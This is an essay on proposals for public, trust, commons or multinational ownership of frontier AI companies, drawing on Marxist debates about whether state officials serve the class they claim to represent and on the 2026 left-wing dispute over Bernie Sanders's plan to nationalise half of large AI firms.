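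The proposal would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The part that runs the models would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. The public laboratories would train only on suitably licensed data, take no advertising money and cooperate instead of repeating one another's training runs.

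This is still a public option, because Google, Meta and others could keep competing. It also avoids the biggest cost of ordinary nationalisation, since a government does not have to pay a trillion dollars for a bankrupt company.

But the reasons a company might fail are also reasons for a government to hesitate to buy it. If the models lose their value within months, the government would be buying a team and would have to keep paying for new models. The whole federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion, is little more than a quarter of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced 278 research awards sharing up to $5 billion, 87 of them for projects led by national laboratories, according to Skinner. Anthropic expected to raise more than twenty times that amount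 from its November share sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so a government that bought the companies would get leases on those chips rather than ownership. The data centres that Schneier and Sanders want to run as utilities belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others, which would not necessarily fail if OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Pay could be the hardest part. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave within days of a change they disliked, and the remaining rival laboratories would surely try to hire them. The national laboratories partly avoid this problem because contractors employ their scientists and can pay them more than the civil service would. Schneier and Sanders would let researchers leave if they wanted higher pay, and after a crash there might be fewer other employers to hire them. If the best researchers did leave, though, the government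 would own little more than the laboratory's name and its ageing model weights.

Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which went public in November. The proposal is best read as a plan to have ready before a crash, because a government that first considered it during one would probably choose between a bailout and letting creditors sell the companies off in pieces.

### Keeping ministers at a distance

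Public laboratories would answer to whoever controlled Congress and the presidency. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (August 2026) argues that a large government stake is unlikely to bring good results in the United States because the very rich have so much political power there. It proposes purpose trusts.

A purpose trust holds property for an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for particular people, such as a founder's grandchildren. The founder, or a legislature, transfers a company's voting shares to trustees and writes the aim into the trust's deed. The trustees vote the shares, appoint directors who will pursue the aim, and may not sell the company for their own profit. Because there are no beneficiaries to enforce the aim, the deed usually names someone who can take the trustees to court if they stray from it. In 2022 the owners of the clothing company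 Patagonia put all its voting shares, 2 percent of the total, into such a trust and gave the rest to an environmental nonprofit.

Jacobin defends the design as pluralistic. One trust might hold a laboratory that worked for hospitals and another a laboratory that built tools for schools, so no single government or board would decide what AI was for. A new president could not dismiss the trustees, which is an advantage over the commission in the Bernie Sanders bill.

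Voters could not dismiss the trustees either. The trusts' accountability would therefore depend on who writes the purpose, who chooses the next trustees and who can sue. The other terms matter too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, is a purpose trust, but the company's founders and employees can together overrule it. The wealthy owners of AI companies are also unlikely to give away their votes as Patagonia's owners did, so a legislature would probably have to compel them. The trusts would then need the government's help to form, even if they were independent afterwards.

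Under commons governance, users make the decisions instead of trustees. Garrido-Merchán tests AI projects against eight principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, and a shared computing cluster could meet all eight.

Suppose 200 university laboratories jointly bought a cluster of 5,000 chips. Only members could use it, and each would get computing time based on what it had paid and what its field needed. The members would vote on that formula and could change it. A manager they appointed would publish usage records. A laboratory that took more than its share would first get a warning, then lower priority, and finally lose access for a term. A panel of members would settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government would recognise the group's right to run itself. If similar clusters appeared in other regions, each would manage its own affairs and send delegates to a national body.

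Garrido-Merchán finds that the existing public programmes fall short on these tests. NAIRR monitors use well, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much each project gets. EuroHPC has national centres within a European body, but its users do not set its rules. Bruch reports that the new NAIRR centre plans a user forum, which would let researchers give feedback but not vote.

BLOOM was the closest thing to a frontier commons. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained the multilingual model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It had 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But BigScience did not own the supercomputer, and could not have trained a second model without another grant of computing time. Garrido-Merchán calls this the compute bottleneck. However well a community governs its data and models, it can still depend on a few suppliers of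 chips.

He thinks a commons lasts only if it pools several layers, because an outsider who controls any one of them can take back control of the rest. He also warns that large companies can free-ride by using open models and tools without helping to maintain them.

Commons governance faces two further problems at the frontier. Ostrom's communities were small enough for members to know who was cheating, and the people affected were mostly members. A model that can find security flaws affects hospitals and banks that never use it, so a vote of its users would leave out many of the people at risk. A large membership would also struggle to keep the weights secret while inspecting everything its managers did. Commons governance looks much more workable for shared research clusters and open models than for the most dangerous systems.

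### Joint ownership by several countries

Most countries cannot afford a frontier project of their own, so some proposals would have governments share one, as they share CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in 2025, she called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is loose, because the gigafactories would be several sites run by separate consortia, while CERN is one laboratory under one council.

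CERN has 25 member states, each with one vote on the council. Their contributions depend on national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. Scientists from many non-member countries, including the United States, work on CERN's experiments. Its founding convention forbids it to do work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public.

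An AI laboratory that copied CERN's rules would publish its weights, and any army could then use them. Belfield rejected the comparison for much the same reason. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept one vote per country, because it would contribute most of the chips and companies and could be outvoted by countries with no AI industry. A publicly owned laboratory for safety research could follow CERN's rules more easily, since its members would mostly want other countries to have the results.

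Some proposals combine shared ownership with a monopoly. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a global moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone except a Multinational AGI Consortium. This would end the race if every country obeyed, but it would need inspectors in China and the United States, and both governments would have to trust the consortium's security.

Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model instead. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites, when America had a commanding lead in the technology. Votes depended on investment, and Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, started with 61 percent. Comsat also managed the system. It could block almost anything, but it needed some support from other members to pass important decisions.

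Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 based each Intelsat member's investment and votes on its use of the satellites, and capped any member's share of the governing board's votes at 40 percent. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter. Non-member countries could also buy capacity. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up international satellite systems that might harm it economically, which protected it from competition for years.

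An AI project on these lines would give the United States a majority at first and a smaller share as other members contributed more money or used the models more. Members could use the models through data centres while the weights stayed under guard, and outsiders could pay for access. The United States would concede less than under CERN's rules, and allies would gain more than under Belfield's plan, in which Washington makes the final decisions. The precedent also suggests how long a shift in control could take, since the United States kept its majority for most of the first decade. If the early years of advanced AI prove decisive, allies would be paying for influence that arrived too late.

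During the Cold War, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could operate side by side without much danger, but if two blocs raced to build the most capable AI, they would still have the problem that a joint project is supposed to solve, unless they also agreed on limits.

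## The Marxist argument that a state is not the class it claims to serve

Officials, trustees or delegates run all such public bodies on behalf of other people. Marxists and their critics have argued about the gap between the two groups for more than 150 years. In Marxist theory, a class is a group of people with the same relation to the means of production, such as factories, land and machines. Capitalists own the means of production, and workers live by selling their labour to capitalists.

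Marxists commonly claim that the state in a capitalist country secures the interests of capitalists, although most of the officials who run it are not capitalists. Some Marxists, and the anarchists they quarrelled with, similarly claim that when a workers' party takes over a state, the officials who rule for the workers are not the workers. The first claim is meant to explain why elected governments so often side with business, while the second is a warning about public ownership. The second has caused more bitterness because other Marxists ran such states for most of the twentieth century.

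### Marx and Engels on the capitalist state

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels called the government of a modern country "but a committee for managing the common affairs of the whole bourgeoisie", meaning the capitalist class. A committee that manages common affairs must sometimes overrule a member, so even this description, which suggests that capitalists give the orders, makes the government somewhat independent of any particular capitalist.

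Events in France led Marx to look more closely at the gap between the state and the capitalist class. Louis Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon, won the presidency in 1848, and in December 1851 he used the army to shut down a parliament that the capitalists' own parties dominated. Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that the French state, with half a million officials and half a million soldiers, now seemed to have made itself "completely independent". Yet he thought most capitalists had welcomed the coup because they wanted a strong ruler to keep order while they did business. Bonaparte gave them railway concessions even as he silenced their newspapers.

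Marx also thought that Bonaparte represented a class, and that this class was the peasants with small farms. They lived in much the same way but apart from one another, so they could not organise: "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented." Bonaparte did little for them. He doubled the wine tax for ordinary people, who bought wine retail, and halved it for the middle class, who bought it wholesale. He also raised officials' salaries and created new posts, because he needed what Marx called an "artificial caste" that depended on the regime for its living.

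In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels predicted that such a state would have to run the post, the telegraphs and the railways, which had grown too large for any other form of management. He denied that this would end capitalism, because workers would still work for wages and the state would become "the national capitalist". The labour historian Walter Kendall, in *State Ownership, Workers' Control and Socialism* (1975), quotes Engels's list of Bismarck's motives for taking over Prussia's main railways. Bismarck wanted to use them in war, turn their employees into government voters and raise money without asking parliament. Engels wrote that if this was socialism, then the army's regimental tailors were socialist institutions too. He did think state ownership was useful in showing that industry could manage without its owners, since salaried employees already did all the capitalists' work.

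### Relative autonomy

Neither man wrote a full theory of the state. The free-market economist Anthony de Jasay complains in *Inventing the State* that some hallowed Marxist passage will support almost any position. In the 1960s and 1970s, the British political scientist Ralph Miliband and the Greek theorist Nicos Poulantzas tried to work out a consistent Marxist theory of the state.

Miliband later summed up much of the common ground in *State Power and Class Interests* (1983), where he argued that the state acts on behalf of the capitalist class but not at its behest. Poulantzas called this relative autonomy, meaning that a state can act independently of capitalists, sometimes against their wishes, and still generally secure their interests. It needs this freedom because capitalists compete. A mill owner who shortens the working day loses money to rivals who do not, so none will do it alone,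 even if overwork and child labour will leave them all short of healthy workers in twenty years. A parliament can limit the hours in every mill at once, over the owners' protests.

Miliband and Poulantzas disagreed about what keeps the state on the capitalists' side. Miliband showed in a 1969 book that senior officials and businessmen came largely from the same families and schools. Poulantzas answered that this hardly mattered, because the state's place in a capitalist economy would make it serve capital whoever its officials were. Miliband objected in *The Capitalist State* that on this view it would make no real difference whether constitutional politicians or fascists held power.

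By 1983 Miliband thought Marxists, himself included, had neglected officials' own motives. He argued that officials want to keep their power, salaries and status. Most also sincerely believe they serve the national interest, which they usually think requires healthy private companies. He therefore described the state and the capitalist class as partners with separate concerns. Companies complain when governments tax and regulate them, but the partnership lasts unless a government threatens capitalism itself.

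The American sociologist Theda Skocpol had gone further, arguing that rulers' interests might conflict fundamentally with those of the dominant class. Miliband found only one plausible case of rulers whose interests opposed everyone else's, which was Germany by 1943, when the war was clearly lost and only the Nazi leaders stood to gain by continuing it. He did not think a theory of the state could rest on such a rare case. But millions of people died in the last two years of that war, so a theory of what states may do to their people has to account for it.

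### Block's mechanism

The sociologist Fred Block thought that relative autonomy contained a contradiction. If capitalists can rein in a state that strays from their interests, they must understand what capitalism needs and be able to act together. But if they are that united and shrewd, the state has little autonomy. In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1977 essay that Jacobin reprinted in 2020, he dropped the assumption that capitalists know what is good for their class and argued that each knows only what is good for his own business.

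Officials, whatever their politics, need a working economy. A slump cuts tax revenue and makes borrowing harder, and voters turn against a government that presides over unemployment. In a capitalist economy, private investors largely determine the level of activity, so officials avoid measures that might frighten them and look for ways to encourage them. Block used the term "business confidence" for investors' general view of a country's political and economic climate. Business confidence gives investors a veto over policy without their having to organise.

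Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which private companies invest $200 billion. A new government promises higher wages and higher taxes on profits. Each company, thinking only of its own returns and not trying to harm the government, postpones a fifth of its planned investment. Spending falls by $40 billion, or 4 percent of output, and then falls further as people who have lost jobs and orders cut back too. The government faces a serious recession.

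Block traced a longer sequence for left-wing governments that press on regardless. Speculators sell the currency, and the government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten investors more than the original reforms did. The government can then retreat or take over industry outright, a step it has not prepared its voters for, and it usually falls. Block had in mind Chile under Salvador Allende, whom the army overthrew in 1973, and he thought conspiracies against such governments were basically unnecessary. The Chilean case cannot settle whether he was right, because the US government was also financing Allende's opponents and restricting his government's credit.

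Business confidence matters less in wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. Military orders replace private investment in wartime, and in a depression investors have already stopped investing, so they have little left to threaten. Block used this to explain Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. New presidents usually reassure the markets by choosing a financier to run the Treasury, but Roosevelt could appoint Henry Morgenthau, a neighbour and friend, and take the country off the gold standard. Pressure from workers also mattered. Officials tended to grant workers' demands in forms that suited employers, so a campaign for public schools might end in schools that trained a docile workforce.

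Block's theory allows exceptions, but it is testable because he named the exceptional conditions in advance. In his 2020 epilogue he wrote that if the Democrats won the presidency and Congress during the pandemic slump, they would have an opportunity like Roosevelt's to pass a Green New Deal, a huge programme of climate and social spending. They won both, but in 2022 they passed a much smaller climate law. Block would expect this, because the economy had recovered quickly by then, which should have restored the investors' veto. But the Senate was also split 50–50, so a single Democrat could defeat a bill. That fits Skocpol (1980), which used the New Deal to argue that Marxists gave too little weight to parties and state institutions.

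The mechanism also depends on officials needing private investors for revenue and jobs. Officials who found another source of both would escape the investors' veto, as the Soviet government did at the end of the 1920s.

### Bakunin's prediction and Marx's notes

Mikhail Bakunin, a Russian anarchist and Marx's rival in the international workers' movement, warned about workers' states more than forty years before one existed. Marx wanted the proletariat, the class of wage workers, to become the ruling class. In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), Bakunin asked whether all forty million Germans would sit in the government, since otherwise a minority would rule the rest. He argued that even if this minority came from the working class, its members would "cease to be workers" once they governed. He expected the new rulers to put banking, trade, industry, farming and even science under the state, whose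 engineers would command the population and become a new privileged class.

In 1874 and 1875 Marx copied long passages from Bakunin's book into a notebook and added replies, which remained unpublished until 1926. In this *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, he wrote that a trade union does not put all its members on its executive committee, yet nobody thinks the committee enslaves the union. All forty million Germans would take part in government, because self-government would begin in each local community. A worker who took office would still be a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council is still a capitalist. Marx thought elections give some people power over others only where voters belong to unequal classes. Without classes, handing out public jobs would be "a business matter". He added that if Bakunin had considered the manager of a workers' cooperative factory,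 his nightmares about domination would have vanished.

The comparison with the factory owner fails because a capitalist on the town council still owns his factory, whereas a worker who becomes a minister leaves his old job and lives on a state salary. The cooperative manager is a much better example, but he is harmless because the members can dismiss him. Marx assumed that workers would have the same power over their state, which was the point in dispute.

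Engels made a similar leap in *Anti-Dühring*. He mocked the idea that state ownership was socialism, but then wrote that the workers would seize power and turn the means of production into state property, after which classes would disappear and the state would gradually die out. Kendall objects that Engels moves from "the state" to "society" as if they were the same. He argues that state officials answer to a chain of command that ends with the government and are never typical of the population, and that workers would still clock in every morning and take orders.

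### The argument in premises

The Dutch astronomer and Marxist Anton Pannekoek made the fullest case that public ownership is not ownership by the workers. He set it out in *Public Ownership and Common Ownership* (1947) and added to it in his *Letter on Workers Councils* (1952).

1. To own the means of production is to have the power to decide how people use them and who gets the product.
2. Under state ownership, officials have this power.
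3. Officials have interests of their own, which differ from those of the workers.
4. Voting for officials does not give the workers this power, unless they can also instruct the people they elect and recall them at any time.
5. So under state ownership without instruction and recall, the workers do not own the means of production, whatever the law says, and officials can run production for their own ends.

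Pannekoek called the power to decide the "right of disposal", which is close to what economists call residual control. Ownership also includes other rights, such as the right to income, and workers may receive a good share of that income. Pannekoek agreed that workers might earn more and have better conditions under public than private ownership, but he still called them exploited because others decided how much they got.

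The workers' lack of ownership follows even without the premise about officials' interests. The Group of International Communists' *Fundamental Principles of Communist Production and Distribution* (1930), by Dutch Marxists of Pannekoek's school, argues that even a benevolent administration that shared out goods fairly would stand above the producers. Officials' own interests matter because they make abuse likely. Bakunin attributed those interests to human nature, but Marx's remark about Bonaparte's officials gives a better explanation, that their living depends on the regime.

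Most democrats would reject the premise about voting, since elected governments do many things because voters want them. Pannekoek answered that under democratic state socialism workers "may select their masters". Suppose workers at a state-owned factory elect a manager for five years, and in the second year she cuts their breaks. They must wait three years to remove her, but could do it within a week if they had a right of recall. But if a ministry set the production target that led to the cut, her successor would have the same target, so the workers would also need some power over the ministry.

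Pannekoek therefore wanted workers' councils at every level. Each workplace would run itself and send delegates to a wider body. The delegates would carry instructions and report back, and the workplace could recall them at any time. He called this common ownership. The English socialist G. D. H. Cole had written that the people as a whole could not manage an industry, just as shareholders could not manage a large company, and that salaried experts would have to do it. Pannekoek replied that most people were workers, who already did the work.

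Workers may well know how to run their own factory without knowing how much steel the whole country needs. Kendall reports that Czechoslovakia alone made about 1.5 million types of manufactured goods, far too many for central planners to track. Delegates from workers' councils would face the same difficulty. They would also constantly meet questions that their instructions did not cover and that somebody had to answer before the next meeting. Recall can greatly reduce officials' discretion but cannot remove it, so the argument works best if recall is treated as a matter of degree.

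Pannekoek was already doubtful about state ownership before the Russian Revolution. In *State Monopoly and Socialism* (1914) he saw no general reason to prefer a state monopoly to a private one, since a private monopolist overcharges consumers for his own gain and the state overcharges them for the treasury. He also thought that state employees were politically less free than private ones, and that unions found state enterprises at least as hard to fight as the largest companies.

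### The Paris Commune and Lenin's workers' state

The usual Marxist reply is that workers can control their officials with the right rules. The standard model is the Paris Commune, the elected council that governed the city for about two months in 1871 after an uprising. Marx praised the Commune in *The Civil War in France*. Voters in each district could remove their councillors at short notice, and public servants, including judges, were also to be elected and open to recall. Officials were to earn workmen's wages. Delegates to a planned national assembly would have had to follow their voters' instructions.

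These rules address the premises, since recall gives voters power between elections and low pay reduces the gap between officials' interests and workers'. But the Commune's limit on salaries was 6,000 francs a year, several times what most Paris workers earned. In May, with the French army outside Paris, a majority of the council gave emergency powers to a five-member Committee of Public Safety, over the protests of a minority. The Commune barely had time to apply its rules before the army crushed it, so no one learned whether recall would have worked in an established state.

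Vladimir Lenin based *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in August and September 1917, weeks before his Bolshevik party took power in Russia, on the Commune's rules. Workers would elect all officials, be able to recall them at any time and pay them no more than a worker's wage. Lenin expected administration to become so simple that everyone could take a turn at it, so nobody would become a bureaucrat.

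Lenin quickly gave up parts of this. In 1918 he approved high salaries for engineers and other specialists, and admitted that this departed from the principles of the Commune. In December 1920 his colleague Leon Trotsky argued that trade unions need not defend workers against a workers' state. Lenin disagreed, and said in his speech *The Trade Unions, The Present Situation And Trotsky's Mistakes* that the unions had to protect the workers from their own state. A few weeks later, in a passage quoted by the British Marxist Colin Barker, he described that state as a workers' state in a mainly peasant country, "with bureaucratic distortions".

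Under that description, officials and workers can have opposed interests, but the opposition is a fault in a state that still belongs to the workers. This raises the question of how bad the distortions must become before the state stops belonging to them.

### Caste or class

Trotsky worked on this question through the 1930s, after Joseph Stalin had expelled him from the party and the country. He agreed with much of the case against Soviet officials. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) he wrote that the means of production belonged to the state, and that the state in a sense "belonged" to the bureaucracy. He told workers to overthrow the bureaucracy, but he called it a caste or ruling layer and denied that it was a class.

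Trotsky argued in *The Class Nature of the Soviet State* (1933) that a class has its own roots in the economy, and that Soviet officials had none. They held no shares or bonds, could not sell the factories they ran and could not leave their posts to their children. They lived off state property, and Trotsky compared them to a tumour, which may kill the body it feeds on but never becomes an organism of its own. Since the state still owned industry, he concluded that Russia was still a workers' state, though a degenerated one. In his view, the workers needed a political revolution to remove the officials but did not need to change who owned the factories.

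Tony Cliff, who founded the British group that became the Socialist Workers Party, found two conflicting tests for a workers' state in Trotsky's writings. At first Trotsky asked whether workers could win back control of the state through reform. When that became hopeless, he asked only whether the state owned the means of production. Cliff objected that workers own a state's property only if they control the state, so workers who have lost that control are not a ruling class in any useful sense, even if the state owns everything.

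Milovan Djilas answered Trotsky's point about inheritance in *The New Class*, published in New York in 1957 while he was in prison. He had been one of the most powerful men in communist Yugoslavia until the party removed him in 1954. He argued that party officials owned nationalised property collectively, and that their rank in the party let them use, enjoy and dispose of it. An official did not need to leave a factory to his son, because the class as a whole kept the factories and recruited new members from below.

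Trotsky's test of whether the bureaucracy is a class is the right to sell and bequeath property, whereas Pannekoek, Cliff and Djilas look to the right to decide how it is used. The right to decide is the better test of whether workers control production, and on that point Trotsky did not really disagree with the others. The word "class" mattered to him because what socialists should do depended on it. In 1939, as war began, he allowed that if the war did not lead to workers' revolutions in the advanced countries, Marxists might have to accept that the Soviet bureaucracy was the forerunner of a new exploiting class.

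### The Soviet Union as a test

During the 1920s the Soviet state owned heavy industry, but some 25 million peasant households grew the country's grain and sold it as they chose. In 1927 many of them held back their grain because the state paid too little for it, which caused shortages in the cities and endangered the government's plans for industry. Without anyone organising it, the peasants were exercising the veto that Block attributes to investors. Stalin broke it by seizing grain and then, from 1929, forcing the peasants onto collective farms. At least five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Block's theory says that officials under capitalism must depend on others' willingness to invest. Soviet officials no longer depended on anyone's willingness to invest or sell, and there was no longer a capitalist class for the state to serve.

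The workers did not gain control either. In 1917 factory committees took over many workplaces, and the Bolsheviks encouraged them. Deutscher (1950) notes in *Soviet Trade Unions* that the party still believed in a centralised state, but at that point mainly wanted to weaken the old one. According to the Group of International Communists, factory managements at first answered to their workers and ended up answering to the central administration. By the end of 1920 appointed managers ran most large factories. When sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded new elections to the councils by secret ballot in March 1921, the army crushed them.

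The rules that were supposed to tie officials to workers disappeared or lost their meaning. In 1932 the leadership abolished the cap on party members' pay. The constitution of 1936 gave voters the right to recall a deputy at any time, which is the Commune's rule almost word for word. But the party chose a single candidate for each seat, and anyone who campaigned against one risked arrest. From 1940 it was a crime to leave a job without permission or to arrive more than twenty minutes late. Recall evidently depends on other freedoms, above all the freedom to organise and to put up rival candidates.

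State ownership did change how income was distributed. Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the best-paid tenth of the population received about a quarter of all income for most of the Soviet period, compared with nearly half before the revolution and again after the 1990s. These figures leave out many of the benefits officials received in kind, such as access to special shops and country houses. Even so, the evidence suggests that public ownership did more to reduce income inequality than to give Soviet workers control.

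When the Soviet Union ended, many officials turned their privileges into property, as Trotsky had predicted. *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Elite* (Kryshtanovskaya and White, 1996) found that about three in five members of the new business elite came from the old ruling apparatus. Trotsky had also expected workers to resist a return to capitalism, but they put up little resistance. Coal miners had gone on strike in the spring of 1991 to demand the Soviet president's resignation, and few workers defended state property when the government began to sell it. They apparently did not think of it as theirs, which supports Pannekoek and Cliff.

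### De Jasay's version

Anthony de Jasay, who was born in Hungary and left after the communists came to power, reached a related conclusion without Marxist premises. In *The State as Class*, part of his 1985 book *The State*, he argues that because the state owns the capital under socialism, the ruling class, if there is one, is the state itself. He thinks writers like Djilas were wrong to call the bureaucracy the ruling class, because officials hold their power on loan.

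He argues that a manager can safely defy an owner only if the owner cannot remove him. Even when a large company's shares are scattered among many people, an outsider can buy them and replace bad managers. The state, as a single owner, can remove its managers far more easily. Like a lord's bailiff, an official may be kind or cruel to the people below him, but he works for the state.

Soviet history supports de Jasay better for some periods than for others. Stalin's police shot 98 of the 139 people who were members or candidate members of the party's Central Committee in 1934, all within a few years. Officials were hardly a ruling class when one man could have them killed. But from the mid-1960s Leonid Brezhnev promised officials secure careers, and many kept their posts until they died, which looks much more like the ruling class Djilas described. De Jasay also thought officials had more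 power under state ownership than they could get as private owners, so he mocked Trotsky's suspicion that the bureaucracy might restore capitalism. Six years after de Jasay's book appeared, many officials chose to become private owners.

De Jasay's challenge to socialists is harder to dismiss. He sees no difference between "state" and "social" ownership until somebody shows how society would exercise its ownership other than through the state. Pannekoek's workers' councils are an answer, but such councils have hardly ever run more than a factory. The longest national experiment was in Yugoslavia, where Djilas helped introduce elected workers' councils in 1950. The councils could vote on their factory's plans, but the Communists remained the only legal party and kept a strong say over who became director. In *The New Class* Djilas wrote that the government had used taxes and other means to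 take back even the share of profits workers had expected to receive.

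## The dispute on the left over nationalising AI

American socialists spent June and July 2026 arguing about this gap between a state and the people it acts for. Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Most writers on the left agreed with him that a few owners have too much power, but they disagreed about whether his proposal would take that power away. According to a column that OccupySF reposted, Michael Harrington, who founded the Democratic Socialists of America, used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and thought the hard part was to socialise it.

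### The case for nationalising

Dustin Guastella, a Teamsters union official, argued for public ownership in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*. Like Sanders, he argued that the companies built their models from the public's work. He added that the public will bear much of the loss if the boom ends badly. He put AI stocks at about a third of the American stock market and 45 percent of the S&P 500. He thinks a crash on that scale would take down the world economy, and that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should end up owning it. After the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the government sold the bank shares it had bought.

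AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already begun, including through direct federal investment, tax credits for data centres and help with foreign sales. If so, the public is paying for an industry of which it owns very little. But covering a company's losses only gives taxpayers a claim to some of its later profits. Showing that officials should run the company requires a further argument.

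Several AI executives predict that their products will destroy a large share of existing jobs. In Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, the philosopher Ben Burgis argued that these executives can hardly call it unfair if the public then takes part of their companies. He also thinks the case for taking more than half is stronger than most people realise. This is a good answer to the executives, but the critics on the left had other worries.

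One Thousand Means, a left-wing newsletter on AI governance, finds some form of nationalisation appealing because the laboratories are in an arms race that politics has failed to coordinate. This argument is about what the companies build, whereas the arguments from data and bailouts are mostly about who should get the money.

### Objection: the state serves capital

Evan Blake wrote on the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS) that the Sanders plan would make the state a "junior partner" of the owners. The site follows Trotsky, but here Blake is closer to Engels, who expected workers to remain wage labourers after the state took over an industry. The same executives would run the AI companies for profit. Blake called the plan a framework for a future bailout, because a government with half the shares would also have a strong financial interest in propping up their price.

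The bill Sanders published six days later gave the public half the votes and half the directors, so "junior" is the wrong word for the public's role as a partner. But Blake's main point does not depend on the number of shares. He thinks any capitalist state exists to defend the ruling class, and that a larger stake would only bring the Pentagon into the boardroom.

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, was friendlier to the plan. In Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026), she called the tax reasonable compensation. But in an article that the news site Bianet translated into Turkish as *Yapay zekâ insanlığın bir ürünüdür*, she argued that owning shares in a company does not guarantee control of it. Elon Musk holds about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares but casts 80 to 85 percent of the votes, so she expected him to keep control of the company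 even if Sanders succeeded. She also thought the public would be unable to stop OpenAI from selling advanced models to the army or persuade Anthropic to stop building models that could cause a cybersecurity disaster.

The bill partly addresses her concern, because it would halve founders' votes as well as their shares. But a federal commission would be unlikely to refuse the federal government's army.

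Rikap's argument about control without ownership is harder to answer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to smaller developers and invest in thousands of start-ups whose work they can steer. They also give away software that becomes the standard, which makes its users more likely to buy their other products. The bill also covers the cloud companies' AI data centres, but a developer would depend on its cloud provider just as much if the public owned half of each.

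Owning shares might also change what the public wants. Writing for the socialist group Workers' Voice, Cooper (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership* that a government that funds social services from AI shares must either support the unrestricted growth of AI or see the services collapse along with the share price. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan makes a similar argument about voters in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*. He lists four fears about AI: inequality, lost jobs, damage to people's ability to think, and machines that escape control. He argues that a fund would ease the inequality but would also lead people to hope for higher profits, which rise as the companies automate more jobs. Nolan would tax and regulate the companies instead. He points out that the US government issues its own currency, so it can send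 people money without a fund, and that inflation is the real limit on its spending.

Nolan probably overstates how far a payment would change people's minds. About $1,000 a year would not reconcile someone to losing a $60,000 job, but it might well persuade pensioners and other voters who have no job to lose.

If the state were thoroughly democratic, so that money could not buy elections and voters could easily dismiss officials, Cooper's complaint that companies buy politicians would lose its force. Nolan's objection would get stronger, since politicians would have to follow voters who wanted a higher share price. The business confidence Block describes would still restrain the government wherever economic growth depended on private investors. Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries, and its government owns a majority of the energy company Equinor. As Blake notes, in 2022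 Norway's Labour government stopped a strike by oil and gas workers on the first day, to keep gas flowing to Europe.

Under complete public ownership, which Cooper and Blake both want, the government would at least no longer have to consider the share price, but it would still need the industry's revenue.

### Objection: the state serves itself

Dean Baker's worry about giving Trump more power over business does not depend on whom the state generally serves. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he anticipates the reply that Trump is an aberration, and answers that Americans elected him twice and so could elect someone like him again. Baker prefers a corporate tax that companies pay in non-voting shares, which would raise money without giving any president a vote. He also favours stricter antitrust enforcement and a standard working week of 32 hours instead of 40,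 with double pay for overtime. Sanders has some of the same doubts about Trump. He told reporters in June that he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing, according to Common Dreams.

Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, published in July, rejects leaving decisions about AI to elected officials. It argues that nationalisation alone would deepen AI's worst harms under the present administration, and that public ownership does not guarantee democracy under any other. Its starting point is whom AI affects and how deeply, so workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest claim to decide.

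Baker's objection would mostly disappear if officials had to do what voters wanted. The July article's objection would still partly hold, because the people a decision affects most are often a minority. For example, everyone who enjoys cheap translation can outvote the translators who are losing their work.

Democratic control within the United States would also do little for foreigners. Rikap called Sanders's plan a nationalist trap, because writers, researchers and programmers all over the world made the material the models were trained on. Cooper mentions workers in Kenya, India and Uganda who correct training data for low pay and have to look at violent and abusive material. Even a perfectly democratic Congress would probably give the whole dividend to Americans, since foreigners cannot vote it out. Rikap wants the fund to belong to the world's people.

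John Case, a former union organiser, reached a similar conclusion on the website of the Communist Party USA, which notes that his opinions are not necessarily the party's. Case (2026) argues in *Nationalization* that AI research is expanding in every country, so one state cannot contain its effects on workers. He also thinks placing AI under a single state could worsen the national rivalry that American, Canadian and Chinese scientists met to discuss at a forum Sanders hosted in April. He calls for international control of AI development and the energy it uses, but does not say which body would exercise that control.

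### Objection: the technology itself is the problem

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* calls for a socialist movement against AI instead of a public share in it. It argues that workers can bargain for better pay when employers need what they know. Investors spend billions on AI so that employers can get that knowledge more cheaply, which moves income and power from workers to owners. A hospital that pays an interpreter $60,000 a year can offer her less, or nothing, once software does most of her job. If the software's profits go to the Treasury instead of to shareholders, she gains only if the Treasury passes them on to her.

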